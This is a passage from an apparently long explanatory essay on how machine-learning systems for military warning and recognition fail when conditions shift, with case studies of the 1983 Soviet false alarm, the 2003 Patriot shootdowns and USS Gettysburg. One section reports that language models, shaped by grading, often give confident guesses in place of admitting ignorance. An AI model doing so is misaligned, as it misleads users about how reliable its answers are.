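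Adding the observer's own alert level and bomber deployments to the inputs could help a model distinguish the two meanings of dispersal. But the model would still need data from past nights when the adversary felt threatened, and there may have been no such nights before the bombers arrived.

### Reweighting the old data

Statisticians have a standard remedy for input shift. Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss on input *x*. If p(y | x) has not changed, the expected loss in the new conditions is

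Σ q(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old conditions, with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x). Testers can therefore estimate performance in the field from old cases by giving more weight to those that will be more common there. Developers can also apply the weights during training, which makes the training objective an unbiased estimate of the loss in the new conditions (*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, 2023).

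Suppose 90% of the test pictures show desert and 10% show snow, and a classifier misclassifies 2% of the desert pictures and 20% of the snow pictures. Its test error rate is 3.8%. If 70% of the pictures in the coming campaign will show snow, each snow picture in the test gets a weight of 7 and each desert picture a weight of one third. The reweighted error rate is 14.6%, which is a much better estimate of its error rate in the campaign.

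The method becomes unreliable with fewer snowy pictures. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures in the test set are snowy, those 10 determine 70% of the estimate, and a mistake on one of them moves it by 7 percentage points. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites research showing that large weights can greatly increase the variance of the results. If the test set has no snowy pictures, p(x) is zero for them and there is nothing to weight.

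Reweighting also fails after a concept shift, because it changes how much each old case counts but keeps the old answers. Giving extra weight to nights when launchers dispersed would strengthen the model's association between dispersal and attack.

Importance weighting is also difficult with modern networks. To estimate the weights for complex data such as images, developers first need a compact description of each image, which they usually take from a trained classifier. But they need the weights to train that classifier properly. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, describe this circular dependency and propose alternating between the two steps, which compared favourably with other methods on three datasets. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication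 project, found that weights had a significant effect early in training that faded later, possibly because a large network can eventually fit every training example, whatever its weight.

### Shortcuts

Some models fail when conditions change because they never learned what their developers intended. Training favours any rule that separates the categories in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and similar test data but fails elsewhere. In the paper's simplest example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

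They also describe software that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. Animals take shortcuts too. Researchers once thought their rats could see subtle differences in colour in a maze, until they found that the rats were smelling the paint.

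Developers often split a single data collection at random into training and test sets. Such a test cannot reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well in both sets. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting far more data doesn't remove the problem, since large collections have systematic biases too.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested for shortcuts in military vehicle recognition. A modern network scored 99.1% on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still scored 73.3%, while guessing would have scored 10%.

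Researchers had known about this flaw in MSTAR for two decades, so Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. With the vehicles removed, accuracy was 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Shaya also trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factories, streets and woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8% on new pictures from the simple scenes and 22.8% on the others. When Shaya blanked out most of the background, accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes rose to 30.8%, which means the background had been misleading the network.

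Most of the loss remained, however, so background shortcuts are only part of the explanation. The blanked-out pictures still showed some ground around each vehicle, and the network may have learned vehicle features that are reliable only in simple scenes. Another network, which its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% in the new scenes. Shaya tried only one training recipe for each network, so other recipes could change their ranking.

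A network can even use the viewing angle as a shortcut. Shaya trained one on radar pictures of all 40 vehicle types taken at a downward angle of 15°, and of 30 of those types at 60° as well. When tested on the other ten types at 60°, it was right 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a network that had seen no vehicle at 60°. It assigned 89.5% of the pictures to one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. A commander who had checked the system on those 30 types would have had good reason to think it worked at 60°.

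### How much accuracy do models lose?

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built an early benchmark, ImageNet-C, by adding noise, blur and other common corruptions to photographs from a large labelled collection. They found almost no difference in relative robustness between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the more accurate ResNet models that followed it.

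*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real changes in conditions. A model that found tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate at familiar hospitals and 70.3% accurate at a new one. The accuracy of software that classifies land use from satellite images fell from 48.6% to 32.3% in the worst region on images from later years. Several training methods designed to resist such shifts mostly failed to help.

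These figures overstate the typical loss, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out datasets where a change of conditions made little difference, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

They also explain how to measure a drop fairly. A model trained on European wheat fields may do badly on North American ones partly because densely planted wheat is harder to count anywhere, so it is better to compare it with a model trained on some of the new fields and given the same test. Most of Shaya's drop from 96.8% to 22.8% remains under this kind of comparison. A network trained on pictures from all five scenes, with somewhat more data, scored 90.8%, although about four-fifths of the pictures came from factories, streets and woodland, so those scenes are not much harder for a network that has trained on them.

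More recent models handle older test corruptions such as blur and noise well, but *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that these are common in the web images the models train on. It introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. One large model scored 99.8% on clean images but between 24.6% and 88.2% on distorted ones, depending on the type. After training on the same distortions, it scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted images still held enough information to identify most of the objects.

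Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory and compared the best person with the best model on each distortion. The best models matched or beat the best people on most distortions, although people did better on the most severe version of one. As in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, the machines did well compared with people on unfamiliar material, but neither had to handle a change in meaning, because a distorted picture of a dog still shows a dog.

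Larger and more varied training data often helps models handle changed conditions. In a study of driving models, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), training on two sets of conditions instead of one raised accuracy in an unfamiliar urban setting from 60.6% to 70.1%, but slightly lowered it in some conditions that the model already handled well. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that training on varied scenes helped robots cope with new surroundings more than training on varied skills did.

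*CNS-Bench* (2025) suggests that more training data may help by making the test less unfamiliar to the model. Shaya's results on viewing angle fit this explanation. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding angles without adding pictures did not help. An army would therefore probably gain more from data collected in conditions close to those of its next campaign than from data that are merely varied. However, the best models in Li and colleagues' tests did well on distortions they had probably never seen, so similarity to the training data can't fully explain performance.

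A higher score in changed conditions also does not guarantee a smaller drop from the original score. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) evaluates models that make predictions from tables, the format closest to a list of warning indicators. Models trained on real data tended to score higher in changed conditions, but their scores did not fall any less. The drops ranged from slight, in a forecast of voting in new places, to much larger, in a prediction of lead exposure among children from a different economic background.

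Models that combine images and language still have trouble with context. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on common objects that had little to do with the rest of the picture or had an unusual form. All ten did notably worse than on ordinary pictures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

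### An opponent who adapts

An opponent in war may choose conditions specifically to confuse the software, whereas a new hospital does not choose its patients for that purpose. Suppose a detector misses 2% of launchers in the open and 50% of those under netting, and 4% of the launchers in the test were under netting. Its overall miss rate in the test is about 4%. An opponent who discovers the weakness can put nets over every launcher and raise the miss rate to 50%. The reported average then has little value to the commander, who needs to know the error rate in the worst conditions the opponent can create.

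Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affected a detector that had learned 15 types of military vehicle from 360 ordinary photographs. Its score out of 100, which combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 when the vehicles were camouflaged. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the score to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the pictures instead raised it to 62.6.

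Training in advance therefore recovered less than half of the loss, even though the researchers knew which kinds of camouflage to expect. It worked well for branches and nets. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the image generator reproduced poorly, the extra training lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. When the researchers adapted the generator using 14 real examples of it, the score rose to as much as 79.8. Armies that quickly collect a few pictures of an opponent's new methods could regain a good deal of accuracy, at least until the opponent changes methods again. These tests covered only 303 camouflaged images and one type of detector.

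Bigger models are only a partial defence against deliberate deception. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on 36 vision models. Ten times more training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data did better than others trained on much more data.

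An opponent can also cause a shift without knowing anything about the software. Commanders move headquarters after an air raid, change radio procedures after an interception and disperse launchers when new bombers arrive. Each of these reactions makes the old data less useful for prediction, and some are responses to the observer's own actions. An opponent that knows dispersal sets off an alarm can disperse its launchers every week until the observer's staff stop paying attention to the alarm.

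An opponent can disrupt some kinds of assessment more easily than others. It cannot change how blast damages a wall, although it can change who is behind the wall. It needs nets, paint and labour to change how its vehicles look. But it can with a single order change what it means when its forces disperse, and the observer may have no example of the new meaning until an attack begins.

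## Can a system tell that a case lies outside what it has learned?

Software with no example of a new meaning could still be useful if it detected that its old examples no longer applied. It could then abstain, refusing to give an estimate and passing the case to a person. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes abstention as the simplest way to deal with unfamiliar inputs, and engineers have developed many methods for detecting them.

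### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The most common method uses the classifier's own scores. Developers treat the highest score as a measure of confidence and choose a threshold below which the software abstains. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would label a picture a launcher if it scored 0.8 for launcher and 0.2 for tanker, but would send it to an analyst if the scores were 0.55 and 0.45. Researchers often compare methods at the threshold where the software classifies 95% of familiar pictures instead of abstaining.

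Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, applied this test to 14 image models. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures also got through. A language classifier that judged how two sentences relate was 96% accurate on familiar material but let through more than 90% of the examples from two other collections.

The method fails because the score only measures how much higher the model rates one listed category than the others. A model trained to tell trucks from cars may label a dog as a truck with a high score if the dog has the features that set trucks apart. It can also give a low score to a familiar picture, such as one that shows two objects and so has two correct labels.

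Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning that a case is unfamiliar. After training, the networks should agree on familiar inputs but are freer to differ on others. However, more training data can make them agree on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues tested a related technique, which estimates the uncertainty in a network's final layer, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as the training data grew. Networks trained on ten years of military exercises could all classify a convoy as part of an exercise even when it is not.

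Developers can also measure how far a case lies from the training data. A network turns each picture into a list of internal numbers, called features. Let *z* be the features of a new picture, *μ* the average features of a category, and *Σ* a matrix describing how the features vary within categories. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Software can use Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new picture is from each category it has learned, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures vary little. It abstains if even the nearest category is too far away. But a network may never have learned the features that would reveal a new kind of object. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance method had an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, because the training had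 not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

One remedy is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Developers can instead train a model to give uncertain answers for a large collection of odd pictures. In one test this improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in changed conditions.

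### How well detectors work

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures and found that none was best overall. On a collection with 1,000 categories, the best single method had an AUROC of 96% for the easier group of unfamiliar pictures and 78% for the harder group. Training on altered versions of the familiar pictures raised the AUROC for the harder group to 82%.

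Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the pictures of familiar objects included blurred, restyled or newly collected ones. The methods tended to reject objects that the classifier should have recognised. A detector with this weakness might reject a known launcher in the snow, yet label a new type of launcher as a tanker because the two look alike.

Unfamiliar cases may also be rare. Suppose they make up 1% of 10,000 pictures, and a detector lets through 95% of the familiar pictures and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. It refers 495 familiar pictures and 40 unfamiliar ones to an analyst, so only about one in 13 referred pictures is unfamiliar. The system treats the other 60 unfamiliar pictures as if they were familiar.

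Larger models help to some extent. Zhang and colleagues found that a network pretrained on a very large dataset did better in every comparison than one trained only on the task. But Li and colleagues estimated that, on a difficult dataset, even the largest model they examined had an error of over 5% that no method using its features could remove.

### What theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They counted an algorithm as having learned this only if its error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of examples grows, whatever kind of unfamiliar input turns up. They proved that no algorithm can meet this standard if there are no limits on what the unfamiliar inputs may be.

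The main obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input. The best response to that input then depends on how common unfamiliar cases are, and the training data contain no information about that. Concept shift is an extreme case because the inputs may look exactly as they did before, which leaves no difference for a detector to pick up.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended that result to a weaker definition of learning. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar.

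Both papers also identify conditions under which detection is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they all lie at least a fixed distance from the familiar ones. They suggest that practical methods may do well partly because popular benchmarks have such gaps. Fang and colleagues found that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. In war, adversaries use camouflage and decoys to try to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector needs.

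### A guarantee and its conditions

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any model. In the common "split" version, developers set aside *n* labelled cases not used for training. For each case, they calculate how poorly the model's output fits the truth, for example as 1 minus the score for the correct category. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, they sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, which is the 90th value if there are 99 cases.

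If the 90th value is 0.85, the software gives a picture every label that scores at least 0.15. A picture that scores 0.8 for launcher and 0.2 for tanker gets both labels, while one that scores 0.95 and 0.05 gets only "launcher". A commander could have the software send every picture with more than one label to an analyst.

For a tolerated miss rate *α*, here 10%, the guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

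The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the earlier cases and the new one is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution meet this condition. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

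*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when conditions change, a new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 92% of desert pictures and 72% of snow pictures. If 10% of the pictures show snow, the overall rate is 90%. In a campaign where 70% show snow, the rate falls to 78%, but the software's stated rate will still be 90%.

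Statisticians can correct for some of these shifts. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores the guarantee after an input shift by reweighting the old cases, if developers know the weights or can estimate them accurately. A similar correction works for a base-rate shift. For gradual drift, the method of Barber, Candès and colleagues in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) substantially reduces the loss of coverage by weighting some cases more than others. If the shift is large and unknown, only a weaker guarantee is available. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that guarantees the chosen rate on average over a long stream of cases.

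An average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a conformal system with a 90% target used the old record of 1,000 tense nights, in which most attacks followed a dispersal of launchers. It would list both "attack" and "no attack" on nights with a dispersal, and only "no attack" on other nights. After the adversary changes its habits, these lists still include the right answer on 904 of 1,000 nights, which meets the target. But they omit "attack" on 96 of the 100 nights when one comes, up from 20 under the old habits.

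Developers can set a separate target for attacks if they have data on enough past attacks. A 99% target requires at least 99. With fewer, the software can meet the target only by listing "attack" every night.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

An army might hope to do without a detector by testing a system so thoroughly that surprises become unlikely. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

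(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death. By the same rule, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 82 years at one trial a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

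Nuclear crises number in the tens at most. If a warning system had handled 30 of them without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. This estimate also assumes independent trials, and a thousand pictures from one flight provide much less evidence than a thousand from separate flights.

A laboratory can simulate 30,000 crises in an afternoon, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of crises the simulator produces. Analysts may also add prior information, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses. This could help with a new radar that closely resembles an old one, but for a kind of crisis that has never happened, the prior information would be largely guesswork.

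Testing a detector of unfamiliar cases presents the same difficulty. Testers would need to run it on about 300 unfamiliar cases, with no misses, to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them. Those cases would have to be representative of surprises that nobody has yet thought of.

### DARPA's experiments with novelty

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to build systems that act appropriately in new situations. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the kinds of novelty the programme covered, including new objects, agents, rules, goals and events. Evaluators measured how often a system correctly detected a change and how many tasks it needed to do so, according to *NovPhy* (2023).

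*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports tests of a program that plays Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games against three simple computer opponents. In each trial, the evaluator introduced a change during one game and kept it for the rest. The program detected between 32% and 90% of the changes, depending on the type. It won 76% of games without a change, and between 29% and 94% with one.

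Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. For the most damaging type of change, the program detected 48% of the changes but won only 29% of the games, not much more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. Among rival teams, the highest detection rate for that type was 24% and the highest win rate was 43%. For another type, the program detected only 32% of the changes but still won 82% of its games, presumably because its usual strategy still worked.

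These results show that software can detect some changes that its developers did not describe to it beforehand. But the Monopoly program could keep playing after the change and learn from what happened, whereas a warning desk may have only one night to make its judgement.

### Whether language models abstain

Language models can answer open questions, so they often have no fixed list of categories to score. Developers can instead estimate a model's uncertainty by asking it to state its confidence, examining the probabilities it gave to its own words, or asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without the relevant knowledge frequently give a plausible answer instead of responding that they don't know.

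One method uses a model's internal numbers to estimate how far its knowledge shaped a reply, and abstains when the resulting confidence is too low. The paper calls the result a significant improvement, with 75% of the given answers correct, but a quarter were still wrong after the method had screened out the most doubtful ones. The method's guarantees are adapted from conformal prediction, so they probably also weaken when new questions differ from those used to set the confidence threshold.

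Grading may be part of the reason language models guess when they are unsure. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score even with a 10% chance of being right. If the test deducts nine points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance exceeds 90%.

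However, Xu and colleagues warn that retraining models to admit ignorance can make them too cautious and may not carry over well to new questions. Training models to reason at length before answering may not solve the problem either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions", according to its subtitle. Many military questions are unanswerable, such as what an undecided general will do next week.

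A model that does abstain may be responding to the wording of its instructions. According to the title of a paper cited in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), abstention can be partly a "prompt artifact". A headquarters would therefore have to test abstention with its own briefings and instructions, and repeat the test whenever it changed them.

### The cost of asking a person

Abstaining makes sense when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from referring the case. If the loss is 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a referral, the software should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. In combat, the loss from a referral depends mainly on the delay.

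*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a military scenario from SAIL-ON in which a software agent scores 1 for completing the mission, a fixed 0.5 for correctly detecting a novelty and aborting, and 0 for exceeding the time limit. An agent that maximises its expected score would abort whenever its chance of success fell below 50%. Soldiers under fire who were counting on the mission would probably give less than half credit for aborting it, while a commander worried about bombing civilians might give more.

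Suppose again that the observer's loss is 100 if an attack catches the aircraft on their airfield, and 20 if the aircraft are dispersed. The software abstains, and the duty officer can phone to find out whether the convoy is attacking. With an 8% chance of attack, calling first is better than dispersing the aircraft at once or leaving them in place without calling, as long as at least some attacks would leave time to disperse after the call.

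In a crisis, the chance of attack might be 40%. Dispersing at once carries a risk of 20, and staying put a risk of 40. If half of all attacks would arrive before the call ended, calling first carries a risk of 24, so the aircraft should leave immediately. While the officer is on the telephone, the aircraft are still on the airfield, so abstaining has the same effect as deciding to keep them there.

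The effect of an abstention depends on what happens before the case is resolved. If software cannot identify a building for a planned strike, analysts can usually get another picture, but an incoming missile keeps approaching while it remains unidentified. Designers have to choose a default action for abstentions in each kind of assessment, and an opponent who knows the default can trigger it by deliberately sending strange signals.

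Referrals also take up staff time. If a desk handles 1,000 cases a day and the software refers 5% of them, at ten minutes each, the staff need a little over eight hours. If unfamiliar conditions raise the share to 30%, they need 50 hours, at a time when a queue would do the most harm. They also receive the cases that were hardest for the software, after it has used some of the time available. If a system had abstained three minutes after the captain of the USS Vincennes first learned of the aircraft, he would have had well under a minute to decide what it was.

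## How have military warning and recognition systems behaved in unfamiliar conditions?

When software refers a case to staff, they at least know that its assessment is uncertain. In the best-documented failures of military warning and recognition systems, the software mostly gave a definite answer, and any doubt had to come from the people who read it.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union built its Oko satellites to spot American nuclear missiles soon after launch. Its ground radars could see incoming warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which might leave Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that detected the hot gas behind a rocket could extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The Soviet military added the Oko satellites to its command system in the early 1980s.

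The satellites' designers knew that reflected sunlight could interfere, so they had the satellites view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, through enough air to absorb most of the reflected light. But shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite on watch and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. Forden and colleagues guess that sunlight reflected off clouds high above the base, where there was less air to absorb it, and reached the satellite's infrared sensors far more strongly than usual.

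The satellite warning system reported one launch, then others as different clouds caught the light, until there were five. The alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the staff who validated satellite warnings before passing them on. Petrov judged the alarm false and took no action, mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. However, the radars could not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later, so at first the lack of radar detections was only weak evidence of a false alarm.

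The number of missiles was much stronger evidence. Suppose the system would show only five launches in one of every 1,000 real first strikes, but in half of all false alarms. Seeing five launches would then divide the odds of an attack by 500. Even if the siren alone had justified a 90% belief in an attack, the count would have cut that to under 2%. This reasoning assumes that an American first strike would be large, which the satellites could not check. It would have misled Petrov if the United States had launched a few missiles by accident or attempted a limited strike.

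American officers had faced a similar problem on 5 October 1960, when a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack after picking up reflections from the rising moon. According to an account at the National Security Archive, an attack made little sense because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations. In both cases the decisive fact was political, and the warning system did not receive it as an input.

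Evidence other than Petrov's word supports the technical part of the 1983 story. The alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields follows from the satellite's orbit, and the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic the next year. Because the two satellites had very different viewing angles, at least one would always be free of reflections. Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

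His reasoning is harder to corroborate because the evidence for it is largely what he said years later. Forden and colleagues infer that the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff, but this also relies on his later recollection that officers there were calling him for information. They also say it is unclear who could have authorised a Soviet launch at the time. The case is therefore good evidence that the system raised a false alarm and that a person recognised it, but much weaker evidence that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

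Sunlight over Montana produced a bright infrared spot, the signal that was supposed to indicate rocket exhaust. Because this signal was familiar even though the scene was new, a detector of unfamiliar inputs might not have flagged it. The second satellite was a better remedy because it supplied information that could distinguish sunlight from exhaust.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines radar, computers and interceptor missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no general role against aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify the objects that the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. The system also sends coded challenges to aircraft, and friendly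 aircraft are supposed to reply automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

Patriot's procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but conditions in Iraq were very different. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Links to other radars and command posts were also weak, so a battery might have little information beyond its own.

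Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, an American fighter and a British one, and killed three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The incidents happened in March and April 2003, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied".

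A largely automatic procedure makes sense when dozens of missiles may arrive within minutes and a slow crew would lose the city or airfield it is defending. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft matters more. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error could lead to a shootdown. For example, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns in two million observations.

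The two shootdowns amount to only about one for every 20,500 flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%, consistent with two shootdowns and nine missile engagements. To lower that share to 1% with only nine enemy missiles, the system could have shot down no more than about one aircraft in 450,000 flights. By the rule of three, showing that a system is that safe would take about 1.35 million flights without a shootdown.

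The aircraft were of familiar types, so the main novelty was a base-rate shift. There were far more aircraft per missile than the procedures allowed for. The failure of IFF made this worse, because an IFF reply was one of the few signals that could have corrected a wrong classification. The investigators warned that the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

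The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but people also made mistakes. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first. More control would help only if the crew had better information than the software, and the time and training to use it.

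### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on its own side despite having more control. The ship was the air-defence ship for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and, like the Vincennes, carried the Aegis combat system.

On the night of 21 to 22 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the attack.

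As the jets came back to land, the cruiser's air picture listed two of them as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each, about a minute apart. The first jet's crew thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer who could have halted the firing did not do so for almost five minutes.

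The Navy's investigation, which it released in December 2025, described failures of both equipment and people.

| | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Telling friend from foe | IFF failed intermittently | The sailors on watch did not know that it was failing |
| Sharing positions | The Link 16 data network was down for about three hours that evening | Staff did not send the air-defence briefing to every unit involved |
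| Following the jets home | The ship reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had faults | Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Stopping the attack | No fault reported | Commanders did not intervene, and the crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire |

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organisational causes, such as too little joint training and a failure to challenge bad decisions. The full investigation blamed the captain but also listed the faulty equipment. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the investigation also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack. Another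 officer could have corrected the captain, but nobody did so forcefully.

However, the summary understates the equipment's role. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected types of ship other than cruisers, and another said that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. If the Navy had only retrained the Gettysburg's crew, other ships would still have had the same fault.

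The two kinds of cause also reinforced each other. Suppose that 95 of 100 approaching objects are friendly aircraft and five are enemy missiles, which never reply to an IFF challenge. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, an object that does not reply has an 84% chance of being a missile. If the equipment is faulty and half the friendly aircraft seem not to reply, the chance is less than 10%. A sailor who did not know about the fault could therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a missile, even with correct reasoning.

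This was a concept shift, because a missing reply no longer meant what it had before. It was also a context-dependent judgement, because interpreting a missing reply correctly required knowing the state of the ship's equipment. Other sailors had noticed the faults for weeks, but this information had not been passed properly up the chain of command. Software could have helped by monitoring how often known friendly aircraft failed to reply and warning the crew when the rate rose.

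The "unknown" label was in effect an abstention that left the question to people who had even less reason to doubt the equipment. Neither trusting nor distrusting a machine works as a general rule, since the Vincennes crew disregarded correct readings and the Gettysburg's crew relied on broken equipment.

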